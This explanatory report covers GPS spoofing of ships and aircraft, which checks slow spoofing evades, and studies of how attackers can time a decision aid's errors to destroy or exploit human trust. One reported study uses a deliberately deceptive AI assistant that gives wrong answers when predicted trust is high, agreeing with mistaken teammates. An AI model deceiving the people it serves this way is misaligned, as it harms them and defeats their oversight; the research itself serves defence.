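*Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeits that the receiver accepts as real. Both are feasible because the real signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, add that civil signals have no encryption or authentication and that their format is public. A jammed receiver loses its position, which the crew usually notices at once, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, sometimes without any alarm. The airline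 trade association IATA therefore treats spoofing as the greater danger in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), written for its member airlines.

Jamming commonly precedes spoofing, according to the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) by OPSGROUP, an international association of people who work in flight operations. A receiver that has lost the real signals searches for new ones and may find the counterfeits first. When jamming comes first, the loss of signal gives the crew some warning. A spoofer can avoid alerting them by matching the real signals and slowly overpowering them.

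### A check that a coordinated spoof can pass

A receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. An invented example with one dimension shows how. Three transmitters stand along a straight road at kilometres 0, 10 and 100. A car is at kilometre 40, and its clock error adds 2 kilometres to every distance, so its receiver measures 42, 32 and 62 kilometres. With x for the car's position and e for the error in kilometres, the first and third readings give

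- x + e = 42
- (100 − x) + e = 62

and therefore x = 40 and e = 2. The receiver did not need the second reading, so it can use it as a check. That reading says that (x − 10) + e = 32, which fits.

If a fault adds 3 kilometres to the second reading, that reading gives x + e = 45, which contradicts the first. Satellite receivers make the same comparison with five or more satellites, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. With six, they can usually identify the faulty satellite and ignore it.

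A spoofer who wants the car to appear at kilometre 45 can calculate what a receiver there would measure from genuine signals, and send signals that produce readings of 47, 37 and 57 kilometres. The solution is then x = 45 and e = 2, which fits all three readings. The check detects only signals that contradict one another, so it misses this attack. It would catch a spoofer who replaced only the first and third signals, because the second would still fit kilometre 40.

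A spoofer must counterfeit more signals to deceive a receiver that uses several countries' satellites. IATA lists such receivers among the possible defences, but says that they cost more and that airlines should examine how well they resist interference across all the satellite frequencies.

### Instruments that share one source

Bhatti and Humphreys traced how a false position spreads through the systems on a ship's bridge, much as Llinas and colleagues traced the dependencies of a military fusion system. IATA's assessment lists the effects of a false position in a cockpit.

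| Instrument | What it takes from the satellite receiver | What a false signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart | Position | Draw the ship in the wrong place |
| Ship identification system (AIS) | Position and speed | Send other ships a false position |
| Track-keeping autopilot | Position | Steer the ship off its route |
| Satellite compass | Heading and position | Show a false heading |
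| Ship's radar in one display mode | Speed over the ground | Make echoes from land appear to move |
| Aircraft flight management system | Position and time | Guide the aircraft off its route |
| Terrain warning system | Position | Give a false warning or none |
| Aircraft position broadcast | Position | Mislead controllers and nearby aircraft |
| Text link to controllers | Time | Break the connection |

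Traditional compasses need only a rough position, and logs that use sound to measure a ship's speed through the water need none. Ships carry a second satellite receiver in case the first breaks, but a spoofer can deceive both at once (a common-mode failure).

*The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, a report from the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, found that radars and radios on modern ships depend on satellite data that they do not need for their main function. An officer who turns from the chart to the radar may therefore find that the same interference has disturbed both. The institute surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains, according to GPS World's *RIN report*.

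### The test on the White Rose of Drachs

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin took control of the course of a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, about 30 miles off Italy. The crew had invited them aboard. Two graduate students stood on the upper deck with a briefcase-sized transmitter and aimed faint false signals at the yacht's two GPS antennas. They gradually made these signals stronger than the real ones. The university's Cockrell School of Engineering reported that no alarm sounded.

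The crew was following a straight line on the chart. The false signals then made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if carried by a current. Suppose the false drift was to the left. The captain turned slightly to the right, and the yacht's symbol moved back to the line. But the yacht had been on the line all along, so the turn carried it off to the right. Each time the false drift resumed, he corrected again and took the yacht farther from the line.

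The captain could not tell from the size of the correction that the drift was false. At the yacht's speed of about 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), a captain must turn by about 4 degrees to cancel a sideways current of 0.5 metres per second. The false drift required the same turn, so the compass showed what he would expect in a real current.

When the yacht was 200 metres off its planned line, the researchers increased the false drift to 2 metres per second. At 700 metres, they stopped the drift and let the yacht continue on a parallel course. Throughout, the captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line. Humphreys, who led the team, recalled that everyone aboard could feel the yacht turn. Its wake curved visibly while the chart showed a straight track.

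According to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, the captain and crew knew about the attack in advance but could not detect the changes of course while out of sight of land. This is weak evidence about how a suspicious crew would behave, because the captain and crew had agreed to take part and the captain's role was to keep the displayed position in the corridor. The test also favoured the attackers because their equipment was on board, where it received the yacht's true position, and the yacht's speed log was out of order. An attacker on another vessel would have to track the yacht by radar, which Bhatti and Humphreys consider routine.

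### Why software missed the slow drift

*Dead reckoning* means calculating a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. After the test, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the yacht's records through a program that compared dead reckoning with GPS. The program raised an alarm if the two differed by more than unpredictable currents could plausibly explain.

The interval between comparisons mattered a great deal. Random currents partly cancel out over time, while a steady false drift keeps growing, so a long interval makes the drift easier to detect. But if the interval is too long, the ship may reach danger before the next comparison. For a ship that must stay within 200 metres of its line, the best interval was about 250 seconds.

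A rough calculation shows why that was still not enough. With the settings in the paper, currents would typically shift the ship by about 40 metres in 250 seconds. If the designers accept only one false alarm a month, the program can raise an alarm only at a difference of a little over four times that, or about 170 metres. The false drift in each stage produced

- slow stage: 0.5 × 250 = 125 metres
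- fast stage: 2 × 250 = 500 metres

between tests. The slow drift would usually stay under the threshold, and after 400 seconds the yacht would already be 200 metres off. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that, averaged over possible starting times, the worst attack would go undetected until too late about 90% of the time.

The program missed the slow stage, but for four of the five test schedules it caught the fast stage before the ship had strayed 700 metres. Calculations show that it would almost always catch an attack in time in open water, where a ship might safely stray 7 kilometres. Spoofing is therefore hardest to detect near harbours and shoals, where a small error matters most, although a ship there is also more likely to have landmarks to check against.

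### The grounding of MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, south of Jeddah, on its way from Sudan. Nobody was hurt. The day before, according to gCaptain, a British naval office that advises merchant ships had announced that several vessels in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference lasting hours. The track the ship broadcast through AIS was erratic.

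Companies that sell tracking data inferred that interference caused the grounding. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward concluded spoofing was the likely cause. Pole Star Global compared AIS reports with a satellite image and attributed a set of stray positions to interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* describes the companies' analyses as independent, but they rely heavily on the same AIS broadcasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ship's operator has not confirmed the cause, and a search found no official investigation report. The shipping association BIMCO writes only that the ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

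An erratic AIS track is good evidence that the ship's receiver was giving false positions, but it does not show which instrument the officers were watching. Windward reported that false positions in early 2025 jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres, and no officer would steer by a chart with an error that large. The officers may have trusted a position with a smaller, plausible error. They may instead have stopped using the chart and then made an ordinary mistake with the radar, or gone aground for a reason unrelated to interference. Recordings from the bridge could distinguish these explanations. The same doubt applies to the cargo ship Meghna Princess, which struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. Bangladeshi media blamed jamming, according to The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025), and the ship's recorded track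 includes positions on land.

Investigators have established much more about a grounding that involved no attacker. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a ferry that ran aground twice on the Swedish coast in October 2023. At 02:00, the date in an outdated GPS receiver jumped back to 2004. The electronic chart rejected the receiver's data and switched to dead reckoning. Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged them all but did nothing else. After that, only small markings on the chart display indicated that the position shown was calculated by dead reckoning.

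That calculation was based on an old estimate of the current, which had the ferry drifting two degrees to the right, but it was actually drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots for about two hours, an error of four or five degrees adds up to between 2.4 and 3 nautical miles. The crew had planned to pass 0.8 nautical miles east of the island of Hanö, but the ferry passed west of it into shallow water.

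The correct information was available on the bridge. The second GPS receiver was working, and one radar showed land on both sides. But that radar also displayed an alarm about its missing GPS position, and the officer on watch concluded that only this radar had a problem. More than an hour after the second grounding, the master told the rescue centre that the ferry was drifting in 30 metres of water. The centre's operator could see from AIS, which used the working receiver, that it was aground. The master accepted this only after a second call, when he checked the position on a paper chart.

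Spoofing could have made every part of this harder. There might have been no alarm, and both receivers and the rescue centre's AIS display could have matched the false chart. Bhatti and Humphreys make a similar point about the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose GPS antenna cable came loose in 1995. Its crew overlooked a missing buoy and trusted a position that was 31 kilometres wrong until the ship ran aground.

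### False terrain warnings

An airliner's terrain warning system warns the pilots to climb when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One part measures height above the ground with radio waves. A newer part, called look-ahead, compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn of a steep slope before the aircraft reaches it. A false satellite position can place a mountain in front of the aircraft on that map, and a false altitude can place the aircraft below the summit.

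A false satellite position can make an aircraft's terrain warning system call "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" when no terrain is near. Hunt's 2026 CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes such warnings on routes near the Iran war, the Baltic and the Black Sea. Participants in OPSGROUP's workgroup considered these warnings the greatest safety concern about spoofing. They found the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that crews were starting to accept the risk as normal.

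At cruising altitude, pilots have a good reason to dismiss the warning. An aircraft at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, and a barometric altimeter confirms its altitude from air pressure without using satellites. The look-ahead function is therefore of almost no use at that height, and OPSGROUP advises crews to switch it off to prevent distracting false alerts, if their airline has approved the procedure.

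False warnings are harder to handle during the descent. The pilots have to remember to switch the function back on, and if they hear a warning among mountains, they can no longer tell from their altitude that it is false. OPSGROUP found that the terrain system may malfunction even after real GPS signals return. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, which is longer than many descents. A pilot who has dismissed ten false warnings over the sea may hear another in cloud near a mountain airport, and have only seconds to climb if it is real.

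A spoofed system can also fail to warn. If the false position is over flat land or water, the look-ahead function has no mountain to compare with the aircraft's path. The same false position can lead pilots to disuse the aid by ignoring a real warning, or to misuse it by taking silence as proof that the way is clear.

So far the evidence that pilots are learning to ignore warnings is mainly professional judgment. In a poll of 2,000 flight crew cited in RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024), 70% rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme, but the poll did not measure how they respond to warnings. Safety officials told The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted some flights without posing major safety risks. Researchers could test whether pilots learn to ignore warnings by giving them false ones at cruising altitude in a simulator and a real one on approach.

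Interference can also weaken pilots' trust in terrain warnings, and may lead to disuse, without anyone intending it. IATA identifies armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference affecting civil aviation, and their targets are often drones and missiles.

### How common interference is and what crews should do

IATA collects recordings from the aircraft of more than 300 airlines and other operators. In these recordings, GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count lost signals, so they may miss a spoofed receiver that keeps reporting a position. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. The Wall Street Journal reported that other analysts estimated spoofed flights rose from a few dozen a day in February 2024 to more than 1,100 a day in August.

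Aviation guidance focuses on keeping other sources of position ready. IATA advises crews to check for notices of interference before the flight and to find out which routes and approaches they can fly with ground-based radio beacons. OPSGROUP advises pilots to set the aircraft's clock to run on its own, if possible, so that a false time does not disrupt the text link to controllers. If the position seems wrong, IATA recommends checking it with air traffic control before trying to repair anything. The controller may have radar that does not depend on the aircraft's receiver.

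This order matters because pilots may at first be unable to tell interference from a fault in their own aircraft. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warns that stress can lead a crew to concentrate on a technical problem and overlook the wider situation. He repeats the traditional advice to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. Hytten of the Norwegian aviation authority, in *GPS spoofing*, also passes on the workgroup's advice to keep several sources of position, including inertial navigation.

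Ships also need a plan for restoring their receivers after interference. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports a Royal Institute of Navigation survey in which receivers needed manual adjustment or a restart to recover fully in 20% of cases. In the same survey, 22% of respondents wanted to learn how to reset the receivers and to have permission to do so.

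### Checks that do not use the satellites

Inertial navigation uses motion sensors to measure every acceleration and turn, and adds them up from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. If an aircraft's inertial position can be wrong by 2 nautical miles after an hour, comparing it with the satellite position will reveal a sudden jump of 50 miles but not a drift of 1 mile over that hour, because a 1-mile difference is within the inertial system's normal error.

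Many aircraft also use GPS to correct their inertial position. This removes accumulated error in normal conditions, but during an attack it feeds the false GPS position into the inertial system that should reveal the attack. OPSGROUP tells crews to turn off this combined mode if their aircraft has it. A ship's dead reckoning has the same weakness, since crews usually estimate the current by comparing dead reckoning with GPS. After a crew stops using a spoofed receiver, their dead reckoning may still rely on a false starting point and a false estimate of the current.

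| Check | False position it can expose | False position that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between satellites | One built from conflicting signals | One on which all signals agree |
| Inertial navigation | A sudden jump | A drift smaller than the inertial error |
| Dead reckoning | A jump or a fast drift | A drift that looks like a current |
| Radar compared with the chart | A clear mismatch with the coast | Any error with no coast in range |
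| Visual bearings | One that does not fit known landmarks | Any error in fog or out of sight of land |
| Depth compared with the chart | One in water of a different depth | One over seabed of similar depth |

Radar and visual bearings are valuable because they measure the ship's position relative to real objects. An officer can take the compass directions of a lighthouse and a church tower and draw a line on the chart for each. The ship is where the lines cross. At night, radar can similarly help locate the ship by showing the distance and direction of the coast. However, it reaches at most about 20 kilometres, and Bhatti and Humphreys report that its picture often fits the chart poorly even in normal conditions, because tides move the shoreline and charts lack detail. Many crews therefore do not compare the radar picture with the chart, or do not trust the comparison.

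The radar must also show its own echoes. Comparing the radar with other ships' AIS positions is a poor test, because those positions also come from satellites and are easy to falsify. *GNSS Man-made Interference*, a set of slides by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, describes a false ship that appeared on AIS and moved like a real one. Avoiding it would have forced the crew into Iranian waters. The crew recognised the deception because the radar showed no echo and they could see nothing through binoculars.

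A receiver with two antennas can detect some spoofing by comparing how each signal reaches them. Real satellites are in different parts of the sky, while all the signals from one spoofer come from the same direction. The receiver can detect this even if the signals give a perfectly consistent position. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this the most promising defence for ships, which have room for the equipment, but expected it to take years to become widespread. An attacker could defeat it with several transmitters in different places, but coordinating them around a moving ship would be far harder than aiming one from its deck.

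## Experiments on the timing of attacks and the growth and loss of trust

A pilot who hears false terrain warnings on several flights probably loses trust in the system gradually, and correct warnings may slowly restore it. An adversary who wants people to abandon an aid can time the aid's errors to destroy as much trust as possible, while one who wants them to accept a false answer can let trust build first. A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment cannot show how trust rose and fell, so some researchers have asked people about their trust after every decision, and others have built models that predict it.

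### Two rules for updating trust

The simplest rule counts correct answers and errors. Guo and Yang proposed a model of this kind in 2021, and Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, adapted it to study how an AI assistant can mislead a team. On average, the model predicts

trust = (1 + a × S) / (2 + a × S + b × F),

where S is the number of correct answers so far, F is the number of errors, and a and b are the weights a person gives to each. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5.

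Suppose the driver with the navigation app gives a correct route a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 3. After nine correct routes, her trust is 10/11, or 0.91. One wrong route reduces it to 10/14, or 0.71, and she needs 30 more correct routes to return to 0.91.

This rule ignores the order of events, so an error from last year counts as much as one from this morning. An alternative lets old experience fade:

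new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × latest result,

where the latest result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The table shows what one error does to trust under each rule.

| Correct answers before the error | Counting rule | Fading memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 falls to 0.20 | 0.50 falls to 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.91 falls to 0.71 | 0.93 falls to 0.75 |
| 99 | 0.99 falls to 0.96 | 1.00 falls to 0.80 |

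If people count the aid's right and wrong answers, an early error greatly reduces trust and a late one hardly affects it. If their memory fades, a late error reduces trust more than an early one, but four correct answers bring trust back above 0.90. The two rules therefore give different predictions for an aid that errs for the first time after a long accurate record. Both describe how people might react to an error, which can differ from how much the error should raise their belief that someone has compromised the aid.

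### Trust after each of 40 decisions

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how 75 adults' trust in a decision aid changed. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the next 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and they chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

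The table gives the average change in trust for each common combination of answers.

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as much after an error as it rose after a correct recommendation. The simple average of the three losses is 4.3 points, and that of the three gains is 1.6. At those rates, an aid that is right about 73% of the time would keep trust roughly level, but trust cannot rise or fall at a constant rate for long because the scale ends at 0 and 100.

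When the aid was wrong, the final outcome also affected people's trust in it. If participants first chose the right picture and the aid wrongly recommended the other, their trust fell by 5.0 points when they followed the aid and by 3.7 when they kept their own answer. After a correct recommendation, whether the final answer was right made no significant difference to trust.

Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, meaning that people judge the same advice more harshly when things turn out badly. Another possible explanation is that participants already trusted the aid more on the trials where their final answer was wrong, so they had more trust to lose. Those answers were wrong because participants had followed the aid, which they probably did when they trusted it more or remembered the picture less well. Either way, people lost less trust after errors that did no harm. This is a weakness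 during an attack, because an error that an operator catches in time is as good a sign of tampering as one that causes an accident.

People also compared the aid's recommendations with their own first choices. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when they had first chosen wrongly, compared with 1.2 when they had first chosen correctly. An error seemed to reduce trust more when they had first been right, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

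The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on the size of a single change in trust. It did affect final trust, which averaged 57 points in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group, because the less reliable aids made more errors and the losses of trust added up. The three groups ranked in the same order on the Buffalo group's 12-statement scale, which participants filled in afterwards.

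Earlier experiments had found a similar imbalance when failures were rare. Yang and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose mildly while a pump worked and fell much more after faults on trials 26 and 40. Such large losses that late fit the idea that memory of earlier trials fades better than the idea that people keep a running count of successes and failures, unless they give each failure a very large weight.

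Nobody in these experiments had reason to suspect an adversary. The participants choosing pictures risked only part of a small bonus and learned the result within seconds. A radiologist who accepts a falsified scan may not learn of the error for months, if ever, and in the meantime she has no reason to lose trust.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on which kinds of error damage trust most. The attacker in the study aims to make people stop using the decision aid.

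Participants recruited online identified birds in photographs, choosing from nine kinds such as sparrows and gulls. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI model that was normally 96% accurate, and then gave a final answer. In the first 16 photographs, the researchers attacked the model five times by adding faint noise that made it name the wrong bird. In the last ten, they did not attack it and measured how much people still relied on it. The analysis covers 225 people who passed attention checks.

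Lu and colleagues varied two features of the attack, which made four groups. The five errors fell either on random photographs or on photographs that people were likely to feel sure about. To find the latter, the researchers had asked 179 other people to identify birds without help and treated strong agreement as a sign of confidence. The wrong answer was either a random bird or the bird least similar to the one pictured, by the model's measure.

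| Comparison | Trust at the end | Agreement with the model | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy photographs, compared with random ones | Lower, but possibly by chance (p = 0.07) | Lower (p = 0.031) | No significant difference |
| Least likely bird, compared with a random wrong one | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

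The choice of photographs mattered because participants were not told the correct answers, so they could recognise an error only if they knew the bird. A model that calls an obvious gull a sparrow looks incompetent, but if it confuses two little-known birds, people may think it knows more than they do.

The model was right about all ten of the last photographs, so anyone who agreed with it was also right. People who had seen it fail on easy photographs relied on it less afterwards and were therefore less accurate.

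These effects were small. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation between people in reliance and 1.5% of the variation in trust. It made no significant difference to how often people switched from their own answer to the model's, which is the more direct sign of reliance. Some of the difference in agreement could have arisen because some groups happened to know birds better than others. Since the model made five errors in every group, the experiment cannot show how much trust people lost compared with people who saw no attack.

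Lu and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates a person's trust from whether they accept each answer. In simulations, an attacker who used these estimates usually gained more than one who followed a fixed schedule, particularly when each attack carried a moderate penalty. But the simulated people followed formulas, one of which the researchers had fitted with the same type of model that the attacker used, so the attacker's estimates may be less accurate with real people.

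The experiment suggests that an attacker who wants people to abandon an aid has more reason to attack easy cases than difficult ones, although security staff might expect attacks on difficult cases because errors there are hard to notice. Lu and colleagues propose protecting the model's answers on easy cases especially carefully, or placing decoys among them to expose an intruder.

### An assistant that needed its teammates' trust

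An attacker who wants people to accept wrong answers has the opposite problem, because each error that people notice makes the next one less effective. Musaffar and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied this trade-off with 25 teams of three students. Each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players chose the question's difficulty, answered it alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each player then divided influence points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The players then saw the correct answer and their score.

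To see how trust leads to damage, suppose that each player divides one point, giving 0.2 to each person and 0.4 to the assistant, and that only one player knows the answer.

- If the assistant is also right, the team scores 3 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.8.
- If there is no assistant and each player divides the point equally among the people, the team scores 3 × 1/3 = 1.0.
- If the assistant is wrong, the team scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

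The team is worse off with the compromised assistant than with no assistant, and the damage grows with the share of points that the players give it.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, a program decided whether the assistant would answer correctly, based on predictions of how the players would divide their points. When the assistant gave a wrong answer, it agreed with a player who was also wrong, so its error looked like support for a teammate.

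The researchers tested two ways of predicting trust. One was the counting rule, with separate weights for trust in people and in the assistant. The other was a neural network that used the round number, who had been right and how well each member had done in the last five rounds. The neural network was better at predicting how players divided their points. The counting rule was worse at this than assuming equal shares for everyone, but slightly better at predicting the teams' total scores. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* describes the counting rule more favorably, as not far behind the network.

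The 13 teams whose assistant used the neural network scored significantly less in the attacked rounds than in the honest ones (p < 0.01). The 12 teams whose assistant used the counting rule also scored less, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The neural network did significantly more damage than the counting rule (p < 0.05).

Teams facing the neural network gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that they learned to distrust it too late to prevent the harm. The teams did not learn to give more points to their best player or fewer to their worst. This may be because the assistant's agreement with players who were wrong made each player's accuracy harder to judge, or because the players were too similar in skill to tell apart in 25 rounds.

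The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. An assistant that began making more errors at random in round 11 would also have lowered the scores, and tiredness or harder questions might have done so too. A group whose assistant stayed honest throughout would have shown the effect of tiredness and harder questions, and a group with the same number of errors placed at random would have shown what the predictions of trust added. The comparison between the two attackers is some evidence that better predictions do more harm, but only 12 teams faced one attacker and 13 the other.

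Musaffar and colleagues then tested whether language models would resist the attack better. They withheld the trivia questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training. Each model received the record of a human team's game, including past results, the current answers and the players' chat, and divided the points in place of the players. This tests a single model acting as an outside judge, although the paper's title mentions teams of language models.

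| Judge | Score over the whole game | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Basis for comparison | Significant drop |
| GPT-4o mini | Slightly below human teams | Significant drop, with the weakest evidence |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Slightly below human teams | Significant drop |
| o3-mini | Slightly below human teams | Significant drop, among the largest |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slightly above human teams | Significant drop, among the largest |

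The two models with the largest drops, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, work through a problem in steps before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake may grow as the reasoning continues. They also give a simpler explanation, that these models had further to fall because they did best in the honest rounds. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

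GPT-4o mini divided the points better when it was given the players' chat, but adding results from more than three rounds earlier made little difference. The chat apparently included information missing from the record of right and wrong answers, such as a player's doubts about an answer. In a follow-up study, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), some language models could recognise the hostile assistant from the teams' behaviour without seeing the questions, but untrained models needed several rounds of evidence.

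### Early failures in a model of drone searches

Both experiments used a fixed plan of when attacks could occur. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) used simulation to compare failures at different points in an operator's experience. Its model reproduces a task in which an operator searches aerial images from a drone for a red circle. Before each search, the operator chooses between an automated assistant, which points towards the target at once but is right only 70% of the time, and a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds.

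The screen also shows when to expect an error. The assistant fails if its data are more than 24 hours old or come from a single sensor. Some operators see only the age of the data, some see only the number of sensors, and some see both.

The model stores each search as a memory of the cues, the choice and the result, and has no separate mechanism for trust. It combines similar memories to estimate how long a search will take with each helper, and chooses the helper with the shorter expected search. Each occurrence of an experience adds to the strength of its memory, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the time since, so it adds 1 unit after one unit of time, 0.5 after four and 0.2 after 25. Recent and frequent experiences therefore count most, but old ones still count a little.

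Lebiere and colleagues had developed the model with data from 16 people, and it made choices similar to those people's. People rated the assistant's reliability between 74% and 82%, depending on the cues, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 81%, all above the true 70%. One likely reason is that operators mostly chose the assistant when the cues were good, so they saw it succeed more often than it would have overall.

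The researchers then simulated five intrusions. Three made the assistant fail in an extra 7% of searches but differed in when the failures came. The other two changed the first third of the searches to make the assistant look better. The table shows how often the simulated operators chose the commander.

| Intrusion | Age shown | Sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
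| Extra failures spread throughout | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Same number of failures, all in the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Same number of failures, all in the middle third | About as when spread | About as when spread | About as when spread |
| Assistant more accurate in the first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander unreliable in the first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Early failures drove more operators away from the assistant than the same number of later failures. Failures concentrated in the middle third had no such effect, so the cause was early timing rather than concentration. This is surprising in a model whose memories fade. It plausibly happens because an operator who has turned to the commander no longer sees how the assistant performs. Bad early memories fade slowly, and few good ones replace them. The driver avoids this problem if she keeps comparing the app's advice with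 the traffic, even on days when she ignores it.

The last two rows show how an intrusion can cause misuse without making the assistant fail. When the assistant was unusually accurate at first, operators later used it in situations where it normally errs. Damaging the commander's reputation had an even larger effect, because people choose between helpers by comparing them. An organisation that protects only its automated aid could therefore overlook an attack on the alternative.

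Removing information did less damage in these simulations. Operators who had learned with both cues and then lost one used the assistant more than operators who had only ever had the remaining cue (85% versus 72% when that cue was age). Their choices were as good or better, because they still benefited from what they had learned.

These are all predictions about people, and Lebiere and colleagues did not test the intrusions on anyone. They also write that early failures lowered the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability, but their table lists estimates of 81% to 83%, slightly higher than without an intrusion. The prediction that early failures change people's choices is therefore clearer than any prediction about what people would report on a questionnaire.

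### Whether visible errors end an attack

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that an attack on a decision aid should be self-limiting, because even small drops in accuracy "will quickly erode" trust, and once people stop following the aid, its wrong answers have no effect. They also recognise that an adversary can leave an aid accurate until people stop checking it, and they call for much more research on such attacks.

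To show how little of the research deals with people, Fan and colleagues examined a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model err. They searched for 15 terms connected with people, which left 5,719 papers. They then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, such as trust and human perception, and checked the closest matches by hand. They judged that nine of the 9,275 papers, about 0.1%, dealt seriously with people. They classed four of the nine under trust and none under the effect of attacks on decisions.

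The count is good evidence that one branch of computer security has neglected the people who use AI models. It does not measure everything known about the subject, because the list leaves out most psychology and military research, so it would not include the Buffalo studies or Daly's experiment with weapons directors. Matching abstracts to short descriptions could also miss relevant papers that use different words.

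The evidence is weaker for the claim that trust erodes quickly. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a typical error lowered trust by about four points out of 100, and about three correct recommendations restored it. Trust in the trivia assistant declined over a 15-round attack, but the teams still lost points. People can also keep relying on an aid after they lose trust in it, as Daly's busy operators did. A few conspicuous errors may well do more harm when lives are at stake, but these experiments do not show it.

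The results of Fan and colleagues' simulation of ten decisions depend heavily on its assumptions. They set the person's accuracy at 90% and the aid's at 80%, and found that two attacks could do more damage than a larger number. But with those accuracies, a person who stops using the aid becomes more accurate. Their algebra for a single attack shows this, assuming that one attacked decision makes the person abandon the aid for good, while ordinary errors do not. The table gives the expected number of wrong decisions out of ten, first with their accuracies and then with the person at 80% and the aid at 90%.

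| Accuracy | No attack | Attack on first decision | Attack on last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 90%, aid 80% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Person 80%, aid 90% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

When the person is better than the aid, an early attack leaves her slightly better off than no attack, because she stops relying on a poor aid. When the aid is better, an early attack does the most damage, because it causes one wrong answer and then leaves her to make nine decisions without a good aid. The loop that Fan and colleagues describe therefore limits attackers who want people to believe false outputs, but not those who want people to stop using the aid, since they succeed when trust collapses.

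The simulation also found that two separate errors did more harm than two in a row, because people regained some trust in between. That result may be fragile. Reliance in the simulation starts at 0.8 and keeps 80% of its old value after each decision, and Fan and colleagues give an attacked decision a score of 0.3. Leaving out the other influences, reliance after one attack is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

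which is exactly the lowest level at which the simulated person still accepts the aid's answers. A second attack straight afterwards brings it down to 0.62, and she stops. A slightly higher threshold would have made her stop after the first attack, and a slightly lower one could have kept her following the aid after both.

How quickly people lose trust matters much less against an attacker who waits. People lose trust only after they notice an error, and by then the decision has gone wrong. Even someone who lost all trust after any error would follow the aid the first time it was wrong, and the attacker may need only one wrong answer, such as one that sends a ship onto a shoal.

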